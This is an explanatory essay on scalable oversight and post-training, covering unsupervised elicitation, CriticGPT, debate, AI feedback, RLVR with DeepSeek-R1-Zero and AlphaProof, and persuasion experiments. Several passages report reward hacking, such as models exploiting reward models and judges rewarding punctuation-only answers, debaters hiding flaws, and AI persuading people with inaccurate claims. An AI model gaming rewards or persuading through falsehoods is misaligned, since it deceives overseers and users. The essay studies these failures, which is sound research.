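The method uses two tests. The first is whether the base model can predict each label from all the others. For example, labelling the statement "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true makes "true" a more likely label for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", because the same idea of harmlessness supports both. The second test is whether the labels are logically consistent. For example, answer A can't be better than B while B is also better than A. Without this test, the method could get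 a high score by giving everything the same label.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method starts with about eight random labels and repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that best fits the rest, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the total score and rejects most of the others. It can change early labels later, so a bad start does only moderate damage.

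Wen and colleagues compared Llama models fine-tuned on these labels with the same models fine-tuned on labels from other sources.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
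| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Training on the model's own labels worked nearly as well as training on correct ones, and better than training on human labels for predicting which answer was more helpful. In that comparison, each human training label came from one person, while the "right" answer in the test was the majority opinion of four people. The result shows that a model can predict a group's opinion better without noisy labels from individuals, but not that it has better judgement than the group.

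The blog posts better test whether a model can exceed its human supervisors, because the correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. Five people who tried the task were right only 60% of the time. A model given examples that people had labelled did much worse than one using its own labels. The model had learned something about how men and women write that these people couldn't teach it, and the method used that knowledge without their help.

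Wen and colleagues also used their method to train a chat assistant from the Claude Sonnet 4 base model. The base model judged which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with high-quality human labels from Anthropic's commercial training. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, perhaps because the human labels for those subjects were particularly good.

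This result is impressive for a method that needs no raters. But the scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, so we can't tell from them which assistant people would prefer. People still chose the prompts and wrote the description of a better answer, and the base model had learned from human text what words like "harmless" mean.

The method can't discover a preference that isn't already prominent in the base model. To show this, Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems and declared that the better poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing. Someone has to tell the model about an unusual personal taste or a company's specific policy.

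A more serious problem is that the labels could be consistent with each other but track the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested this with several unsupervised methods, including a relative of internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute. In one experiment, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually accurate, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. In another, the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Many methods then did worse at finding the correct solution.

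They also tried methods that learn from correct labels on a much easier task. None of the methods worked reliably on all of these problems, and combining several helped only partly. They didn't test internal coherence maximisation, which might do better, but neither of its two tests requires the labels to be true. For a base model pretrained in David Silver's imaginary flat-Earth world, "the Earth is flat" would presumably fit very well with everything else people had written. Replacing raters with the base model's own judgement removes the limit set by the raters' judgement, but the model's judgement can still reflect mistakes in its training text.

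### Critics that find mistakes

People could also get help with judging while keeping the final say. A rater who has to approve a long program may not have time to look for every bug, but can often confirm one that someone else points out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques that point out bugs in code. Contractors inserted bugs into code so that the researchers knew what a good critique should mention, and the model learned through RLHF to write critiques that people rated highly.

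CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones. The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They spent a median of 50 minutes on each task and knew Python reasonably well, but they sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge that a program required. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can improve on the people who rate answers, which is the relevant comparison for RLHF. It doesn't show that a critic is better than expert programmers.

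Critic models also make mistakes. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. A person working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone and caught a similar number of real ones, so the human rater was still contributing something.

This approach depends on whether raters can check the critic's claims. They can easily check a claim that a program crashes on empty input by running the program, but they can't easily check a claim that its design will cause trouble in two years. If raters reward critiques that merely sound perceptive, RLHF will train the critic to write those.

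### Letting two models argue

Someone who doesn't trust a critic could ask a second model to reply to it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method like this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models defend different answers to a question and take turns pointing out flaws in each other's arguments. A human judge then picks a winner. The models are trained to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

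The main theoretical argument for debate is an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they require. In the analogy, the judge is a computer whose running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Such a judge can settle any question in NP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, if a model supplies the right evidence. Factoring Yudkowsky's products of two primes is an example, since the judge can check proposed factors by multiplying them. One model is enough for this, without a debate.

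The same judge can settle any question in PSPACE if the two debaters argue perfectly. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP. A typical question is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game. Suppose the game lasts 40 moves and the second player has 10 options at each of 20 turns. A written proof would have to cover 10²⁰ sequences of replies, far too many for anyone to read. In a debate, one model plays as the first player and the other as the second. If both play perfectly, the winner of that one game is the player who can force a win, so the judge only has to follow 40 moves and check the final position.

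Debate works for the same reason on other questions with this structure. A long argument might have thousands of steps, but the opponent needs to attack only the weakest one, and the judge needs to examine only that step. So in principle, a judge could reach correct verdicts on questions whose full answers they couldn't follow.

The result assumes that the debaters are perfect, that the judge is always right about the last step, and that someone can find the flaw in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano, who had organised debates between people, explained in 2020 that a dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that neither side knows where the mistake is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to a false step, so the judge has no good reason to believe them.

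Experiments with human judges have been more encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate two possible answers to questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

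This is the opposite of what happened when raters had three minutes and heard from only one model. Training that model for approval made the raters more likely to accept wrong answers. In a debate, an opponent who knows the story can expose an invented quotation. But the judges knew less than the debaters only because the researchers had hidden the story from them, and the debaters could show them verified quotations from it. Quoting a sentence from a proof can't make the proof understandable to a judge who lacks the mathematics.

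People also bring existing opinions to real questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. People were more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after a conversation with a single AI adviser, and the benefit was larger for those with mainstream views than for sceptics. Studies like this show that debate can help people judge claims that experts have already settled, but they don't test questions on which the debaters know more than the experts.

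Some researchers see debate more as a way to make a model's answers consistent than as a way to inform a judge. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) groups debate with internal coherence maximisation and other methods that improve accuracy without outside labels. On this account, all of them favour sets of answers to which the pretrained model assigns a high joint probability. That would explain how accuracy can rise without new information from people, but it would also mean that pretraining limits how well these methods can work.

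### Models as raters

The cheapest way to strengthen the judge is to replace the raters with a language model, which is often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Developers describe what makes an answer good and have the model make the comparisons. The rest of the training can be the same as in RLHF.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared AI feedback with human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), on tasks that included summarizing Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI feedback 71% of the time over those of the fine-tuned model it started from. They preferred the summaries of a model trained on human feedback over the same baseline 73% of the time, which is practically the same rate.

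In most of these experiments, the model that made the comparisons was larger than the one being trained, so the smaller model might have been learning from a better one. But when Lee and colleagues used a labelling model of the same size, people still preferred the resulting summaries to the fine-tuned model's 68% of the time. A more capable labeller can't explain this result. A better explanation is that a model can recognise a good summary more often than it writes one on the first attempt. Swamy and colleagues explain the benefit of a separate reward model in the same way.

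Other reported gains from AI feedback came almost entirely from replacing a weak teacher model with a stronger one. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues examined a common training recipe. Developers would fine-tune a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then train it using comparisons made by GPT-4, which seemed to improve it greatly. When the researchers had GPT-4 write the answers too, supervised fine-tuning alone gave better results than the whole original recipe.

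That finding matters for anyone who hopes to use AI feedback to get past the limits of human raters. A developer can improve a weaker model by training it to copy a stronger model's answers or preferences, but the developer of the strongest model has nothing better to copy. The experiment with a labeller of equal size is the relevant evidence for that developer, because it shows that a model can improve somewhat using feedback from a model no larger than itself, on a task where people could still confirm that the summaries had become better.

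## Does training on checkable results remove the limit?

The developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy, but for some tasks nobody needs to judge the answers. In *Lecture 5* of a course on post-training, Lambert contrasts explaining opportunity cost with answering "What is the sum of all primes less than 20?" Someone has to decide how clear and complete the explanation is, but a program can score the answer by checking whether the final number is 77.

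Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on results that can be checked. This addresses Silver and Sutton's complaint about raters who judge an answer before seeing its results. Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR can also take a model beyond what pretraining made possible.

### From a check to an update

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with GRPO, as Olmo 3's developers later did in a modified form. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem, a program marks each one 1 or 0, and training makes each solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

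advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary, and dividing by it gives extra weight to whichever result is unusual.

| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
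| 0 or 16 | none | none |

Training applies the same advantage to every token of a solution, so if a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistake, training reinforces the mistake too. Over thousands of problems, though, a habit such as checking arithmetic will appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so training will favour it.

The program checks only the final answer. It gives the full reward to any method that reaches 77, even one that raters would find ugly or suspicious, and nothing to a confident bluff that ends in 78. The judgement limit therefore doesn't apply where the check is sound.

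People still have to supply the text used to train the base model. They also write most of the problems, and for a typical mathematics problem somebody has to know the answer. The model may find a better method than the person who set the problem, but it can't train this way on a problem that nobody has solved. Some checks don't need a known answer. For example, a proof checker can confirm a proof of a theorem that no one had proved before.

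Checks are also sometimes wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (August 2026), reports that accepting wrong answers generally does more damage than rejecting right ones. Rejecting a correct answer because of its unfamiliar format mostly slows the model's learning, but the model can learn to produce some kinds of wrong answer if the checking program accepts them.

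### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of RLVR on its own is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained it from DeepSeek-V3 Base without supervised fine-tuning, because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. Their prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer.

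The problems covered mathematics, programming and logic. The reward gave equal weight to the check on the answer and a check on its format. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

Training lasted 10,400 steps of 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Either way, the trained model scored well above the average for human competitors.

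The solutions also became much longer. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one algebra problem, it broke off with "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. No one had demonstrated this during fine-tuning, although the pretraining text must have included many examples of people correcting themselves.

A KL penalty normally keeps a model close to its starting point. Guo and colleagues used a weak penalty, and every 400 steps they replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model they were training. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty therefore applies to at most 400 steps at a time. Over 26 such stretches, the model could move far from the base model.

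R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Guo and colleagues then made a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning that included preference-based rewards.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | Final R1 |
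|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Arena-Hard (chat, with GPT-4 as judge) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero, trained only with automatic checks, did almost as well as the final R1 in mathematics and better in science. The other stages mainly made the model better at following instructions and writing answers that a judge would prefer. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them encouraged the model to exploit the reward model. Those preferences came from DeepSeek-V3's comparisons of pairs of answers, so human raters contributed little directly to R1's mathematical ability.

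Pretraining deserves much of the credit. The base model could already solve some AIME problems, which gave the training correct solutions to reinforce. Guo and colleagues describe their method as unlocking the potential of pretrained models, given hard problems, a reliable check and enough computing power. Lambert says several sources suggest this kind of training only became workable with base models from about 2024 on.

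### AlphaProof

R1-Zero's training checks only the final answer, which doesn't show whether a proof is valid. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. David Silver co-wrote the paper, and the system's design is close to what he and Sutton recommend.

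AlphaProof builds a proof from tactics, which are short commands that change what remains to be proved. One tactic might split a claim about all whole numbers into one about even numbers and one about odd numbers. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how much work is left. A search program uses these suggestions to explore many possible proofs, and Lean rejects any invalid step. Each tactic subtracts one point from the reward, which encourages short proofs.

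The system started with human knowledge. Hubert and colleagues pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics. Reinforcement learning required many more problems than people had written in Lean, so a model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into around 80 million formal ones.

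Some translations changed the meaning of the original, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting formal statement. Nobody had to supply the answer or check that the statement was true. During training, AlphaProof improved steadily on problems excluded from the training data, starting from the level it had reached by imitating human proofs.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before returning to the original. Even if it always fails on the original, it may solve some of the variants and learn a technique from them.

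| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

A TPU is a Google AI processor, and the Putnam is an undergraduate math competition. The Olympiad problems leave out geometry because Mathlib didn't support it well enough. Training on variants clearly helped, but 500 TPU-days is a thousand times as much computing as 12 TPU-hours, so we can't tell how many of the extra proofs a longer search alone would have found.

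At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Experts had translated the five problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

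Other models have since reached the gold-medal standard, but AlphaProof remains a particularly clear case of learning without raters. Its success is confined to problems stated using a fixed library of concepts. Hubert and colleagues point out that research mathematics also involves inventing new concepts, and they regard a sense of what is interesting or beautiful as an open problem. Lean's check that a proof is valid does not measure whether the theorem was worth proving.

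### Rare successes and new abilities

R1-Zero's improvement on AIME doesn't prove that it learned to solve problems the base model couldn't. The base model might have solved the same problems occasionally, with training only making those successes common. This is the reach limit, and researchers usually test it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

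pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that is right 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right, is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%. Training that raises its pass@1 to 90% makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already find the answer within 256 attempts nearly always.

Training can even raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has 100 problems of four kinds.

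| Number of problems | Base model's chance per attempt | Tuned model's chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

The tuned model solves 54% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with about 20% for the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model solves about 77% and the tuned model only 60%, because the tuned model no longer finds the answers to 20 problems.

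Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to RLVR-trained versions of the same models. On six mathematics tests, the trained models did better when given a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and problems with images.

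With hundreds of attempts, a model might sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

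As one model trained, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so training had brought out only part of what the base model could already do.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its own base model however many attempts each was given. This makes sense because a stronger model's solutions can include ones that the smaller model would never have written.

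Yue and colleagues also argued that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning, because it gave that reasoning a high probability. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems. Their results concern the RLVR runs available in early 2025, which didn't include R1-Zero. They left open whether much more training could eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities, and suggested that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might be necessary.

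Several later findings support their main point. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, these problems were not very far beyond the base model's ability, since on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct.

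Training can also work with rewards that contain no information about the answers. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which random rewards, or rewards for format alone, improved some models' scores. A random reward can't teach a model mathematics, so those improvements must have come from abilities the models already had. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites a related result that sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's probabilities can match or beat reinforcement learning.

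### Longer training and longer tasks

The opposing case rests partly on results from longer training. ProRL, a 2025 study, trained for much longer than usual. According to Yang and colleagues, this produced lasting gains in coverage on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but coverage plateaued on others. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, early training mostly taught a model to format its answers. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored format, so a model that seems to plateau in a short run may still improve with more training.

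*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the model couldn't solve within 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. As training continued, the losses cancelled more of the gains, which an average score would hide. When training used only the problems with the lowest success rate, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Training on easier problems could lower pass@256, presumably because the model had little left to learn from them and grew more likely to repeat the solutions it already produced most often.

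Some of the loss therefore seems avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and most of the method's advantage came from preserving the model's ability to solve them. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues instead that every gain in pass@1 comes with some loss in pass@k. If so, the loss doesn't always show up in average pass@k. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo model on grade-school mathematics and found that pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% while pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

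Bangera and Gupta nevertheless conclude that training only brings out existing knowledge. Classifiers that looked for reasoning mistakes in the model's internal activations hardly improved during training, which fits their view. The model's initial pass@256 was also high, so it could already solve most of the problems. But the last 2.4 points came from problems it had not solved in 256 attempts at the start, so they are weak evidence for this conclusion. This gain isn't strong evidence against it either, because it is small and comes from one small model.

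A model may also gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at old ones. Suppose a base model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time. It will complete a 40-step task in about 1.5% of attempts, but a 400-step task in fewer than one in a billion billion. If training on shorter tasks raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it will complete the 400-step task in 1.8% of attempts. It can now do a task that it could not have completed before in any realistic number of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

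The same thing may happen when a task requires combining several skills. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested tool-using models in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), varying both the number of attempts and the number of interactions with the environment. Reinforcement learning expanded the range of sequential tasks the models could solve, where each search for information depended on earlier results. On simpler tasks, it mainly made the models succeed more often at what they could already do, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Supervised fine-tuning on matched data reduced the range of sequential tasks the models could solve, so Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to the models' own exploration.

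None of this helps if a model never produces a success of any kind. In *LLMZero* (2026), every training method scored 0% on nine chemistry tasks because the 4-billion-parameter base model couldn't write valid descriptions of molecules. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups of attempts, and gives a way to calculate how many groups are needed before training starts. The requirement held for different algorithms and model sizes.

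Increasing the number of attempts in a group helps little when success is very rare. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one success. If the chance is one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 will. Developers can get around this by training the model on easier problems that teach part of the skill, as AlphaProof does with variants of a problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

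The 2026 results conflict less than their titles suggest. On short mathematics problems, RLVR mostly makes the model more reliable at finding solutions it already found occasionally, and it can make the model stop finding some others. On longer tasks, and in training runs that keep working on problems the model rarely solves, there is reasonable evidence that RLVR extends what the model can do in any practical number of attempts. Lambert still lists whether RLVR discovers new abilities or elicits existing ones as an open question. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an existing ability, since some people would include a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts and others wouldn't.

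Even if training could only make more common the answers a base model can already produce, that would not limit the model to what people know. If a base model writes a correct proof of an unproved conjecture once in ten thousand attempts, a proof checker can identify it and training can make proofs like it more common. The limit would then depend on how good the base model's rare attempts are, and those need not be worse than the best human work.

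### Where no exact check exists

For the explanation of opportunity cost, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The criteria might be that the answer mentions the value of the best alternative given up, includes a concrete example, and doesn't confuse opportunity cost with money already spent. Another language model then checks the answer against each item, and the total becomes the reward. Some systems use a separate rubric for each prompt, often based on an expert's answer.

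A rubric makes the standard easier to inspect than a single score does, and it can improve judgements in specialised fields. Yang and colleagues describe a medical system, Baichuan-M2, that has a model talk to simulated patients and scores its replies over several turns. But the judgement limit still applies, because a rubric depends on the judgement of whoever writes it. An answer earns no credit for being excellent in a way the writer never considered, and it can satisfy every item while containing a serious mistake that the rubric doesn't mention.

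Yang and colleagues arrange these methods on a five-level ladder, according to what people still have to provide while the model is learning.

| Level | Source of rewards and tasks | Errors that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People supply an answer, preference or judgement for each item | Mistakes in individual labels |
| L1 | Reward models, rubrics or model judges apply human criteria to many answers | Missing criteria; a bias towards length or style |
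| L2 | Rewards come from the model's own confidence or agreement, stored references, or events in an environment | Mistakes that the model repeats; loopholes in tests |
| L3 | The system also generates or selects tasks and environments | Invalid, trivial or impossible tasks; too little variety |
| L4 | Rewards, tasks and the model develop together, while people set aims and safety limits and carry out independent checks | The model and its judge adapt to each other while real performance stalls or falls |

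In RLHF, the raters' comparisons belong to L0 and the reward model to L1. Mathematics problems with answer keys also belong to L0, even though a program marks them, because each new problem needs a new answer. Lean's verdicts belong to L2. By these definitions, AlphaProof's practice variants are a step towards L3.

The levels describe who supplies what during training, not how capable or reliable the model is. L2 also groups together very different kinds of reward. It includes both Lean's check of a proof, which is independent of the model's judgment, and a reward for agreement among the model's own answers, which depends entirely on that judgment.

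In the simplest version of an agreement reward, the model answers a question 16 times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one. Suppose seven answers are 12, five are 15, and the other four are all different. Training then makes 12 more likely even if the right answer is 15, just as sampling at a low temperature favours a popular chess move even when it is bad. Yang and colleagues report that models trained this way often improve at first, but after long training can collapse into giving the same stock answers, which earn the full reward because they all match.

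Yang and colleagues cite cases in which model judges rewarded answers that contained only punctuation or a generic opening that sounded like the start of careful reasoning. A model trained against a judge that has no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Those answers may also get high scores from judges in other model families, so adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

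Training on checkable tasks could avoid these problems if the reasoning carried over to other tasks, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did. They also cite a study that found much less benefit for general question answering than for checkable reasoning. During the development of DeepSeek-R1, a round of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, while the Arena-Hard chat score fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

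A modest number of exact checks may still limit the errors of a less reliable judge. In a system called SPELL, one part of the model answered questions and another judged the answers. When the judge learned only from its own majority votes, its errors accumulated until it marked every answer correct. The developers limited this drift by testing the judge's updates on questions where a fixed rule could decide whether an answer was correct.

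## Where do current models exceed human experts, and which training accounts for it?

Commercial models typically go through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning, so when one beats human experts at a task, the result alone doesn't show which stage was responsible. To credit human feedback, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same model that differ only in whether they received it. They would also need to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on what raters like, because a model trained to please raters has an unfair advantage when raters judge it.

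Suppose human experts score 50 on such a measure and the model trained with feedback scores 60. If the version without feedback scores 40, feedback raised the model above the experts. If that version already scores 55, other training put the model ahead and feedback only widened the lead. The experts' score and the finished model's score aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

Both versions also need the same supervised fine-tuning, since a raw base model may fail simply because it doesn't attempt the task. A jump from 40 to 60 wouldn't show that feedback had taught the model anything new, because the feedback may only have brought out an ability the model gained in pretraining.

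Comparisons like this are rare. The early experiments with summaries and web answers included models trained with and without human feedback, but mostly measured what raters preferred. Developers of commercial models seldom release the version from before preference training. The Allen Institute for AI releases every stage of Olmo 3 Think, but that model's preference pairs contain no human judgements, so comparing its stages can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

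### Changing people's minds

Researchers can measure persuasion by whether someone's opinion changed, without deciding which arguments were good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in the UK. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

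The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
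|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for over several years. Compared with the control group, the average donation was 6.6 pence higher after a conversation with a canvasser and 21.3 pence higher after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6.

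In the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. They could use it to practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours with the tool, they included more facts, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

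Limiting the AI's speed and length made much more difference. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

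The AI systems beat some of the world's best debaters at changing minds by text, largely by supplying more material in the same conversation. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that they had better arguments or knew anything the debaters couldn't have found out. Their speed comes from computers, not from any stage of training. Pretraining probably supplied most of the facts, and post-training may have affected how readily the models used them. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. In the donation experiment, the effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

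These experiments meet only half of the test. They measured outcomes that didn't depend on raters, but Hackenburg and colleagues used finished models from several companies and didn't compare them with versions that had received no human feedback.

An earlier study led by the same researcher does separate the effects of some of the training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a set of open models the same conversational fine-tuning. Among these models, each tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with a further 1.8-point shift in opinion.

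Post-training could affect how persuasive a model is more than size does. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. The researchers treat the two versions as equal in scale and different only in post-training. Their trend across all models predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundred times as much computing. But OpenAI hadn't published what changed between the versions, so this is evidence for post-training in general, which can include human feedback, AI feedback and other methods.

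The researchers also trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to persuade. Fine-tuning them on 9,000 of the most successful conversations from an earlier experiment made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. The Llama models then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points. Going by the trend for the open models, pretraining would need nearly 20 times as much computing to produce the same gain.

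Using the reward model to choose replies raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already post-trained, the gain averaged only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies may have varied less, leaving the reward model less to choose from.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to meeting the whole test, because it compared the same model with and without a reward learned from people and measured how much opinions changed. But it included no human experts for comparison. The smaller Llama's 9 points can't be compared with the debaters' 8.3 either, because the two studies used different issues, participants and control groups.

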